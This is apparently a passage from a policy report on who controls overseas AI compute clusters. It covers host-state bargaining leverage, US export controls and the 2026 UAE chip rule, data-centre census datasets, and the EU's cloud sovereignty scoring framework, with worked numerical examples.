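Governments and companies are considering stronger buildings, underground sites and defences against drones. UAE officials have hinted at underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM put advanced security at up to 5% of construction costs, which would be about $60 million for the hypothetical site's land, buildings and utility works. Brookings doubts that even costly defences would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, and says no agreement with a host state can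 guarantee a site's physical safety.

A global cloud company can move its customers' work to other sites after a strike. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that this is much harder for a state that runs its own infrastructure. A host that had seized a cluster and expelled the cloud company would have the same difficulty, and the companies that could replace its chips would already have cut it off.

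## How bargaining power shifts over time

Seizing a cluster or cutting off its supplies hurts both sides, so governments and companies usually gain more by threatening these steps than by taking them. A party's power over a cluster gives it leverage when the threat of using that power changes what another party does. The other party has to believe the threat, and the threatened step has to hurt it more than giving in would. The party making the threat must also stand to gain more than it loses by making it.

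Suppose the local firm in the hypothetical cluster demands an extra $50 million a year from the American lab and threatens to cut the site's power for a month if the lab refuses. A lost month would cost the lab, say, $200 million in delayed work. Considering only the first year, the lab should pay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 25% chance of a blackout, because a quarter of $200 million is $50 million.

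The lab will judge that chance partly by what a blackout would cost the firm. A month without power would cost about $70 million in lost rent, at $2.3 million a day, which is more than the firm hopes to gain in a year. If the technicians cut power only to the lab's racks, the loss would be about $47 million and the threat would be somewhat easier to believe. The firm might accept either loss if it expected the higher rent to last for many years.

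A threat can lose its force once someone carries it out. In 1962 Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American oil companies, and the next year the United States cut off its aid. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, recount that the Sri Lankan government then nationalised nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had no more aid to lose. A home state that revoked every chip licence for a country at once might lose its leverage in the same way.

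### The obsolescing bargain

A demand that a company would reject before it invests may succeed five years later. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, it can choose between countries, so a host government has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has dug a mine or drilled wells, it cannot move them. The host can then raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or take over the business. Vernon imagined hosts asking at this stage, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

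As skills spread in the host country, local competitors may also emerge, which makes the foreign company easier to replace (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004, *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*).

There were many cases of the kind Vernon sought to explain. Thomas and Worrall cite figures showing that governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Rich countries changed terms too. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

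To see how much a host could take, suppose a foreign operator pays $3 billion for a cluster itself, unlike the cloud company in the hypothetical cluster. It expects to earn $3.6 billion over the life of the contract, after running costs and in today's money. If it left, it could sell the equipment for $1 billion.

Before spending the money, the operator would have refused terms worth less than $3 billion. Once it has spent the money, it will accept any new terms worth more than $1 billion, because it cannot recover the other $2 billion by leaving. The host can therefore demand almost $2.6 billion of the expected $3.6 billion, which is the operator's whole profit of $0.6 billion plus $2 billion of its outlay.

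An operator that foresees this will not build the cluster, and the host will get nothing. Thomas and Worrall reach the same result for any relationship that lasts only one period, because the host would certainly expropriate and so the company would not invest.

### A second delivery of chips

The host has a reason not to raise its demands if it wants something more from the operator. Suppose the operator plans to deliver new chips in two years and will cancel if the host raises its demands. The delivery would be worth $3 billion to the host in rent, taxes and computing for its ministries. By raising its demands, the host would gain up to $2.6 billion now but lose $3 billion later, so it does better to keep to the contract.

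That calculation depends on how confident the host is that the chips will arrive. If it thinks they have only an 80% chance of arriving even if it behaves well, its expected loss from raising its demands is $2.4 billion, so it should take the $2.6 billion. In this example, the chance must be at least 87% to restrain the host. A home state that grants export licences unpredictably therefore weakens its own companies' protection. A host government that needs money urgently, or expects to lose office soon, will also care less about a delivery two years away.

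The restraint on the host disappears after the last delivery. If both sides know that the second delivery is the last, the host will raise its demands as soon as those chips arrive. The operator will expect this and not send them, and the host, expecting no chips, will have no reason to delay its demands.

Thomas and Worrall avoid this collapse by assuming that the relationship has no known end. In their model, the host can confiscate a whole year's output at any time, and the company can respond by never investing again. Under the best agreement that both sides will keep, investment starts below the efficient level and then grows. The company delays its payments to the host so that the host always has more to lose by breaking the agreement. When output is unusually valuable, the host is more tempted to seize it, so the company has to promise more for the future. For a cluster, that might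 happen during a chip shortage, when rents are high.

Some companies have staged their investments for this reason. Thomas and Worrall give the example of Imperial Oil, which cancelled an oil sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. When the company resumed the project, it planned to invest in six stages, and an executive said it wanted to make sure "the incentives are still there".

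### Why a cluster is not an oil field

In an AI cluster, such stages arise without the operator planning them, because the chips age. An oil field can produce for decades without the company that discovered it, but after three years the captured chips in the earlier seizure example could do only about a third as much as new ones. The host's bargaining position is strongest just after a delivery and weakens as the chips age. When the host needs replacements, the supplier can ask for new terms.

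Research on other industries also suggests that technology protects the investor. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He concluded that bargains in manufacturing do not inherently shift in the host's favour over time, although they do in mining and oil. Eden and colleagues explain that a company can keep the host dependent by supplying a stream of new investment and technology. They also describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government's bargaining position was strongest when the companies first wanted to enter the market and weakened as they built close relationships with local suppliers and dealers.

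Local and foreign allies can help a foreign company even in mining. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built such alliances, recovered nearly the full value of its investments, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing. Governments have since signed investment agreements that protect companies against renegotiation, so a host now has to get the first contract right, as *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* points out.

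The biggest difference from Vernon's cases may be that the local firm pays. In the hypothetical cluster, it has spent the whole $3.8 billion, while the cloud company has invested little that it could not use elsewhere. If the cloud company asks for a higher fee in the second year, the local firm will accept any terms that leave it better off than finding another operator or selling used chips. Vernon's reasoning still holds, but here it favours the foreign company. The local firm can improve its position by training engineers who could replace the cloud company's, much as oil-producing countries trained their own.

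Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare "sovereign AI" with the oil concessions that gave Western companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies offer to build in any country. A developer that dislikes one host's terms can therefore look for another with enough electricity. But they also warn that when new contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal control, many of these countries had only token authority because they could not examine what the companies were doing. A local firm that owns 50,000 chips but cannot interpret the operator's records would be in a similar position.

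### Network power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes a source of leverage that does not depend on who paid for a project. Farrell and Newman argue that international networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

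SWIFT, a Belgian company, runs a messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

Advanced AI chips give Washington a similar position. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can currently provide high-end chips at scale, so it could make continued supply conditional on commitments from the Gulf states. Switching from Nvidia to another American vendor would not free buyers from US control, because chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals, according to EnterpriseAM. Washington can use export licences to restrict supply, and the reports and customer checks that come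 with them give it some information about buyers.

Farrell and Newman expected states that feared this kind of pressure to look for ways around the hubs, and critics of American export controls make the same point. The Chinese company Huawei lost access to advanced foreign-made chips in 2020, and by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The Gulf states are also spreading their investments. Just Security reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral, and that the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. Mistral also uses Nvidia's chips, however, so Abu Dhabi gains another host and another AI developer but still depends on American chips.

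Chavez (2025) notes in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a CSET paper, that revoking export licences can be politically difficult and financially expensive, and that Washington would do it only after the damage had occurred. American suppliers also lose sales when licences are revoked. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that a "genuine lock-in effect" between the big American cloud companies and the Gulf would make it hard for a new Congress to reverse course. Other states also control critical supplies, as China showed in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports.

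These objections limit the use of this leverage but do not remove it. Washington can probably obtain reports, customer checks or a ban on particular equipment in return for chips that a buyer cannot get elsewhere. It would find it much harder to force a host to abandon a project, or a policy that the host regards as vital.

### Gulf money and American AI companies

The Gulf states also have leverage. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. But these shares carry few votes. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October, no Gulf investor held the 5% stake that would have required disclosure.

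An investor's leverage over an AI developer comes mostly from the next funding round, much as the operator's leverage over the host came from the second delivery of chips. A developer that expects to need more money from Abu Dhabi next year has a reason not to offend it now. A stock market listing weakens that reason because the developer can then raise money from many other investors.

Chavez warns that Gulf financing could "invert leverage." A chip company might favour large orders from the Gulf over the needs of the American public sector. AI companies might compromise on governance or human rights to keep their access to funding and markets, and foreign capital might influence Washington's export decisions. It would be hard to prove from outside that any of this had happened, since companies rarely disclose concessions they make to please investors.

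Energy could add to the dependence. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* argues that if American companies came to rely on Gulf electricity to train their models, the Saudis and Emiratis could gain immense long-term leverage. For now, this could happen to only a few companies, since most of the largest AI sites are in the United States.

### The war with Iran and the July 2026 rule

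The UAE's clearest success in Washington came in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security eased restrictions on chip exports there after the UAE had supported the US campaign against Iran. The bureau wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, trade between the two countries and the UAE's system of export controls.

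According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Emirati officials had sought chips since the Biden administration. They lobbied against the war but joined it after Iran attacked their country, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. They then asked the White House again for better treatment, pointing out that India had received trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016, a status the UAE gained in 2024. An American official told the newspaper that the UAE's decision to fight had shown it to be a reliable ally.

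No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the export status the UAE gained, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The UAE is also the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their rules, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*.

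It is less clear what Washington received in return beyond the help it had already received. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology.

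In terms of the two-stage example, Washington made much of the second delivery available in advance. It keeps some leverage because it can still tighten the rule, and G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless the Bureau extends it. According to Just Security, the decision could be vulnerable if relations in the region change or a new administration takes office. But the UAE can also withhold future military cooperation and investment. Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states can cite the rule as a precedent when they ask for the same treatment.

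### World Liberty Financial

Critics offer another explanation for the UAE's success. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The Wall Street Journal found that Trump reported $263 million from the sale in his financial disclosures for 2025.

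MGX, which the July rule singles out for favourable treatment, also has a link to the company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the fund used World Liberty's USD1 for its $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. An issuer normally invests the dollars that back its tokens and keeps the interest, so at 4%, $2 billion of tokens would earn about $80 million a year while they stayed in circulation.

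Democrats in Congress called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a hearing in July that it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme", and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or with World Liberty executives, and he defended the new rule as a major achievement.

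Public evidence does not show that the investment caused the rule. The Emirati campaign for chips began before World Liberty existed, and the war gave Washington an unrelated reason to reward the UAE. However, Kessler's testimony covers only his own conversations, and officials may want to please a president without being asked. Before the November midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers said that if they won control of Congress, they would investigate whether the investment had influenced chip approvals.

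The obsolescing bargain helps explain why a buyer would seek this kind of influence, whatever happened in this case. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, argue that a company that has sunk money in a country and fears that the government will change the terms has an incentive to influence the country's politics. A Gulf company that has built data centres for American chips is in the same position with Washington, because it needs American permission to install or replace the chips.

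### Gradual expansion beyond the reviewed terms

Leverage can also disappear without any bargain. Chavez calls a series of small changes that take a licensed site away from American safeguards "drift". In his example, a Gulf operator begins with 100,000 licensed chips. To meet rising demand, it adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each change is minor and appears to comply with the rules, so none prompts officials to review the whole system again. After several rounds, the operator is running a site that American officials never assessed. If it added 5% more chips every three months, its chip count would double in about three and a half years.

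Drift is hard to stop because the available threats are either too weak or not credible. Refusing a few thousand chips hurts the operator very little, and the operator is unlikely to believe that Washington would revoke permission for the whole site over one more building, though that would hurt it badly. Officials also have more to monitor as sites grow, and Chavez found no central US body responsible for watching how exported AI systems are used. Since Chavez wrote, the July rule has exempted approved buyers in the UAE, which removes another occasion for review.

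Chavez proposes making a site's scale one of the criteria for access to American technology, with special monitoring for the largest sites. A licence might, for instance, require a new review whenever a site grew by 20%. If the limit were set in megawatts, officials could check it partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, but an operator could replace old chips with more efficient ones and do far more computing on the same power. A limit on total computing performance would catch that change, but officials would need the operator's records or an inspection to enforce it.

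## Datasets and scoring schemes for control

An official watching for drift at a licensed site, or a ministry choosing a cloud service, needs a way to compare who controls different clusters. Researchers have mostly counted data centres by features that outsiders can see, such as their location and the company that runs them. The European Commission has instead questioned companies seeking its business and scored their answers.

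### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Large cloud companies divide their services into regions, each a group of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers choose a region when they rent machines. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) lists every region that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered in October 2023. It also records which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each, based on the companies' websites and customer interfaces. The list has 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips.

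The type of chip mattered as much as the number of regions. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions with the H100, the best chip then available, were in the United States. The UAE had three regions, none of which offered any of the five chips.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), extends the census to nine companies, which together have about 70% of the global market. It examines how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies sell the chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, and in nine of these countries the chips were suited only to inference.

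The American share of the 132 regions depends on whether one counts by location, operator or chip supplier. The United States hosted 26, or 20%. American companies ran 87, or 66%, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*, so at least 61 of those were abroad. American chipmakers supplied more than 95%, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. That figure is probably a share of regions, since the census does not count chips. The European Union hosted 27 regions, but European companies ran only six worldwide.

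Under one scoring scheme, a country's compute sovereignty is highest when domestic companies operate the data centres on its territory. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet this criterion. Because it ignores chip vendors, a European country can meet it with Nvidia chips that are still subject to American export rules.

The census counts a region with 100 chips the same as one with 100,000. The OECD, which has developed the method further with Oxford researchers, calls this the main limitation in *The geography of AI compute*. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, including three from the large cloud companies, how many chips each region had. None could or would give a number, but they generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type. The census therefore probably understates how much computing is in the United States.

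It also leaves out private clusters and smaller cloud companies, and the 2023 version left out Google's own AI chips. The data come from cloud companies' websites, which identify the company that sells the service, but that company may rent the building, or even the chips, from someone else.

### Who operates 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues counted projects outside the United States and tried to identify the operator of each. In 2024 they ran the same query about data centres, supercomputers and government clouds in Perplexity, an AI search tool, for each of 193 countries. Where the results were unclear, they searched Google and industry databases, and they checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

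| Operator's home | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these were much larger than average. Richardson and colleagues could link investment to American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, to Chinese but not American operators in eight, and to both only in Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

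More than half of the projects have no known operator, so American companies' share of investment could be from 48%, if they ran none of the unidentified projects, to 84%, if they ran all of them. For AI projects the range is 56% to 81%. American companies accounted for about three quarters of the investment whose operator is known, but their share of the total is probably lower, because large cloud companies advertise their projects and small local firms often do not. Some governments also conceal their supercomputers, and Richardson and colleagues think their own estimate of the Chinese share is too low.

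They define an operator broadly, as any company that runs a data centre or provides cloud services from one. They started from a list of well-known companies and counted each as an operator unless a check showed that it had supplied only money or hardware. The list includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix could lock a customer out of the building, but unlike Microsoft or Amazon, it has no control plane through which to reassign that customer's chips.

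Richardson and colleagues use investment as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects publish their number of chips. One entry in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests how misleading this can be. An Abu Dhabi government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The hypothetical cluster costs about as much, $3.8 billion, but has 50,000 chips of the same generation. The Abu Dhabi budget presumably covers much besides chips, but a ranking by investment would place the two side by side.

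### Newer counts

The dataset ends before the large Gulf deals of 2025, and newer counts measure somewhat different things. The CNAS index, last updated in August 2026, covers 185 government-backed AI projects. More than three fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Between April and August, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%.

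CNAS counts partners in any role, so a company that sold some servers counts the same as one that holds all the passwords. Its investment totals also mix announced plans with money governments have already spent.

By November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 individual sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. In September, it estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Only three were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI labels its identification of each site's owner and users as confident, likely or speculative. The other datasets would be more useful with similar labels, because without them readers could mistake a guess about the operator for something confirmed by a signed contract.

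Epoch AI also estimates who owns the world's AI chips, wherever they are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would therefore not count toward the Chinese share.

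The same article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing, so a list of owners leaves out two of the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes a separate estimate of how much computing five leading developers use. The estimate combines the companies' statements about power capacity with financial filings and analysts' estimates.

### The European Commission's levels and score

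The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out how officials would judge bids to supply cloud services to EU institutions. In April 2026 the Commission awarded the €180 million contract to four providers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). In June it published *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* for other public bodies that want to use the method.

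The framework has eight objectives. *Strategic sovereignty* concerns who owns, finances and directs the provider, and *legal sovereignty* concerns the provider's exposure to foreign law. *Data and AI sovereignty* includes who holds the encryption keys. *Operational sovereignty* is the ability to run the service without foreign help. *Supply chain sovereignty* concerns where the hardware and software come from, and *technology sovereignty* concerns how open they are. The last two objectives are security and environmental sustainability.

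For each objective, officials assign a level from 0 to 4. At level 0, foreign companies have exclusive control and foreign law governs the service. At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, EU law applies, but foreigners keep indirect control because the service depends on them in important ways. At level 3, their control is only marginal. Level 4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependency.

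The guidance requires a service at level 2 on strategic sovereignty to keep running if its foreign technology supplier withdraws, though it may lose updates and security patches, as France's S3NS would if Google withdrew. Level 3 on legal sovereignty requires that no foreign law apply and that EU member states have no exposure to export controls. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out any service that runs on Nvidia chips.

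Bidders in the tender answered 43 questions, 19 of them separately for each technical layer, such as computing, storage and networking. Officials used the same answers to set the levels and to award points. An offer's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and the tender required at least level 2. Officials compare the offers that pass by a weighted score:

score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

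The example below uses the European Commission's weights but assumes that each level is worth a quarter of an objective's points. The Commission's own calculator gives each answer a separate value.

| Objective | Weight | Level of offer A | Level of offer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| Legal | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Operational | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 3 | 3 |
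| Technology | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| Security | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Environment | 5% | 3 | 4 |
| **Overall level** | | **3** | **2** |
| **Weighted score** | | **75%** | **90%** |

Offer B has a higher score than offer A but a lower overall level, because its weakness on legal sovereignty determines its level and takes only 5 points off its score. A buyer that requires level 3 must reject B. If the buyer requires level 2, both offers qualify and B gets more credit for sovereignty, although other aspects of quality can still decide the contract.

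For control, the lowest-level rule makes more sense when any single weakness can stop the service. A foreign court order that closes every account does the same damage however many European engineers the provider employs. An average works better when the provider can make up for a weakness elsewhere. For example, a service with few European components may be safer if it keeps plenty of spares.

Under the lowest-level rule, a service could in principle fall below level 2 because of the environmental objective, for example if its provider had not documented its energy use. That has little to do with who can switch the service off. The guidance leaves the final decision on levels to the evaluator, who could presumably avoid that result.

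### Objections to the framework

PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* objects that a bidder at level 2 could beat a European provider at level 4 on the weighted score, as the worked example illustrates. The Commission answers that the level takes precedence over the score. But each buyer sets its own minimum level, so this protects only buyers that set a demanding one.

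CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objects to scoring sovereignty at all. CISPE's *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) compares sovereignty with organic food, which either meets the standard or does not. CISPE calls the score an average of weighted averages that can hide inconvenient facts, and predicted that most European providers would score below the big American companies. It prefers separate labels for "sovereign" services and for "resilient" ones, whose customers keep technical safeguards despite some foreign elements. Providers have declared more than 40 services under CISPE's scheme, according to ITPro's *New framework allows EU firms to check if 'sovereign' cloud services are truly sovereign*.

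CISPE has a commercial interest in a strict definition, because its European members compete with the American companies that such a definition would exclude. Its argument against averaging is still sound when a customer fears one particular event, such as a foreign order to suspend service. The argument is weaker for dependence in general, which comes in degrees, and CISPE's own scheme has a second label for the services in between.

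Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, faces a similar complaint about its criteria for cloud autonomy. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that CISPE accuses the agency of accepting big American cloud companies as subcontractors. The Commission's guidance is stricter on paper, since it tells evaluators to examine the whole chain of subcontractors and suppliers.

The Commission lists two shortcomings of its own scheme. The first is that no provider can reach Level 4 for now, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. The Commission suggests relaxing the level temporarily, which would also help to separate providers that a hostile buyer could easily take over from those it could not. The second is that officials had to spend considerable effort checking providers' self-declared answers. The Commission wants more standardised questions and evidence, which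 would save time, but a provider could still make its emergency plans sound better than they would prove in a test. AWS's disconnection exercise in October 2026 was such a test, though a limited one.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The framework guides public buyers, whereas the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would put sovereignty requirements into law. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that 25 chief executives of European cloud companies asked for rules on ownership and "effective control" in March 2026, before the proposal appeared. They wanted rules like those of the European Defence Fund, the EU's defence research programme.

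*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes the proposal's four tiers, which require different degrees of European ownership and local hosting depending on how sensitive the work is. For sensitive work, the Act would largely exclude non-EU providers. For other work, it would mainly require that data stay in Europe, so American and Chinese companies could keep most of that market.

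Tiers avoid the averaging that CISPE dislikes, because a service either meets a tier's conditions or fails them. They also let a government pay for independence only where it is needed. Huynh expects higher costs and, for a while, less capable services in the sensitive tiers. The Act's protection would depend on how officials classify each task. A ministry that wrongly put its intelligence work in a low tier could lawfully buy services for that work from a company that must obey a foreign government.

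### The hypothetical cluster under each scheme

The Oxford census would record the hypothetical cluster as one region in the host state, with an American provider and American chips, but only if the cloud company offered capacity there to the general public. If the company served only the lab and a few local tenants under private contracts, the census would leave out all 50,000 chips.

Richardson and colleagues would count the whole $3.8 billion as an American-operated project, although the local firm paid for it. They might also list the local firm as an operator, since its technicians run the power and cooling. The project would then have operators from two countries, and the result would depend on how the researchers divided the investment between the two countries.

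The Commission's framework measures European control, so using it elsewhere means replacing "EU" with "host state". In this example, a ministry in the host state is buying the cloud company's service, keeps its own encryption keys and stores its data only at the site, and the vendor does not let customers audit its firmware.

| Objective | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 1 | The service stops if the cloud company withdraws |
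| Legal | 1 | The cloud company has no separate local entity to shield it from American orders |
| Data and AI | 2 | The ministry controls its keys and the location of its data |
| Operational | 1 | Engineers abroad run the control plane |
| Supply chain | 1 | Nobody local can inspect critical software in the chips |
| Technology | 2 | Tenants can move work that uses common free software |
| Security | 1 | The cloud company monitors the systems from abroad |
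| Environment | 2 | The site publishes its energy and water use |

The overall level is 1, so the Commission's tender would have rejected the service. Each level earns a quarter of the points, which gives a weighted score of 32.5%. If the cloud company then set up a separate local company and gave trained local engineers the credentials to run the site on their own, the strategic, legal, operational and security levels could each rise to 2, and the score would reach 45%. The overall level would stay at 1 until the vendor also opened its firmware to audit. Under the proposed Act, the original cluster would probably not qualify for the tiers for sensitive work because its operator is American, but its location might be enough for ordinary work.

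These answers differ because the schemes focus on different parties. The census gives the host state some credit for having the machines, while the 775-project dataset assigns them to the operator's country. The framework assesses control from the position of a local customer, whose service would end if the operator left. None of them gives the local firm much credit for owning everything at the site, although that firm, unlike the cloud company, could keep the chips after a dispute.

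| Scheme | Powers it covers best | Powers it largely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford census | Observing and excluding, through the provider's identity; part of sustaining, through the chip vendor | Using, directing capacity, removing the chips |
| Richardson and colleagues | Observing, excluding and directing capacity, through the operator's identity | Using, removing the chips, sustaining |
| European Commission | Observing and sustaining, through questions about keys, logs, staff and suppliers; part of excluding | Using, directing capacity, removing the chips |

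All three schemes largely leave out who uses a cluster. The census records which chips a customer could rent but not who rents them, and Richardson and colleagues record a project's intended purpose but not its tenants. The framework assumes that the buyer is the user. An American official worried about Chinese tenants would learn more from an operator's billing records than from any of the three.

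The framework also counts only foreign companies and governments as threats. It assesses whether a provider could withstand the loss of a foreign supplier, but not whether the host's police might take the machines or a ministry might demand another customer's share of the chips. For the American lab, the threat is the host state, which could most easily take over the lab's capacity at level 4, where the staff and law would be local and no foreign company could shut the cluster down.

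The datasets and scoring schemes also largely leave out time. The framework comes closest to including it, since level 2 on strategic sovereignty allows a service that keeps running after a cut-off without updates, but it does not specify whether the service must last a month or five years. The datasets record where a site is and which companies are involved, so they can miss a change in the law, such as the July 2026 exemption for the UAE, which left each site's territory, operator and chip vendor the same.

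## Four Gulf partnerships compared

The companies behind the largest Gulf projects have disclosed few of the facts needed to score a cluster's independence, such as who holds the passwords and who bought the chips. In October 2025 Chavez compared four of these projects using only public sources. Two are in the UAE: Microsoft's partnership with G42, and Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies. The other two are in Saudi Arabia, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Nvidia have separate deals with HUMAIN, an AI company that the state's Public Investment Fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. The American companies' roles range from running the cloud to selling the hardware.

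### Chips planned and chips approved

A preliminary 2025 agreement between the US and the UAE would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies building in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would get 400,000. The plan's duration and final total were still uncertain when Chavez described it.

At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the computing equipment for 500,000 chips draws about a gigawatt. Stargate UAE, the country's flagship project, was due to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026, enough for about 100,000 chips. For now, buildings and electricity probably limit the UAE more than the reported ceiling does.

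The first approvals for the Gulf companies themselves were much smaller. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each, according to EnterpriseAM. The GB300 is a newer Blackwell model than the one in the hypothetical cluster. Each company's full allowance would take up about 70 megawatts of capacity, and G42's was about a third of its reported yearly share.

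Washington has since treated the two countries differently. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register exempts eight American companies from chip licensing in the UAE, and G42 and Core42 too, at least until the "U.S. companies" deadline in April 2027. It does not cap the number of chips or divide them between G42 and the American companies. The governments may still privately hold each other to the four-to-one split, but an exporter who sold G42 more than a fifth of the UAE's chips would not break this rule. Washington will also learn less about buyers, since the Bureau of Industry and Security expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year for the UAE across all kinds of goods.

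Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI with the United States in November 2025, but its companies still need licences. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke a Saudi licence for a particular product or user, and that it "may be ephemeral". She suggests that the UAE's closer defence partnership and the American export control officer stationed there help explain the gap between the two countries, since it is unclear whether HUMAIN has a similar compliance arrangement. She thinks ties to China explain less, because both countries have them.

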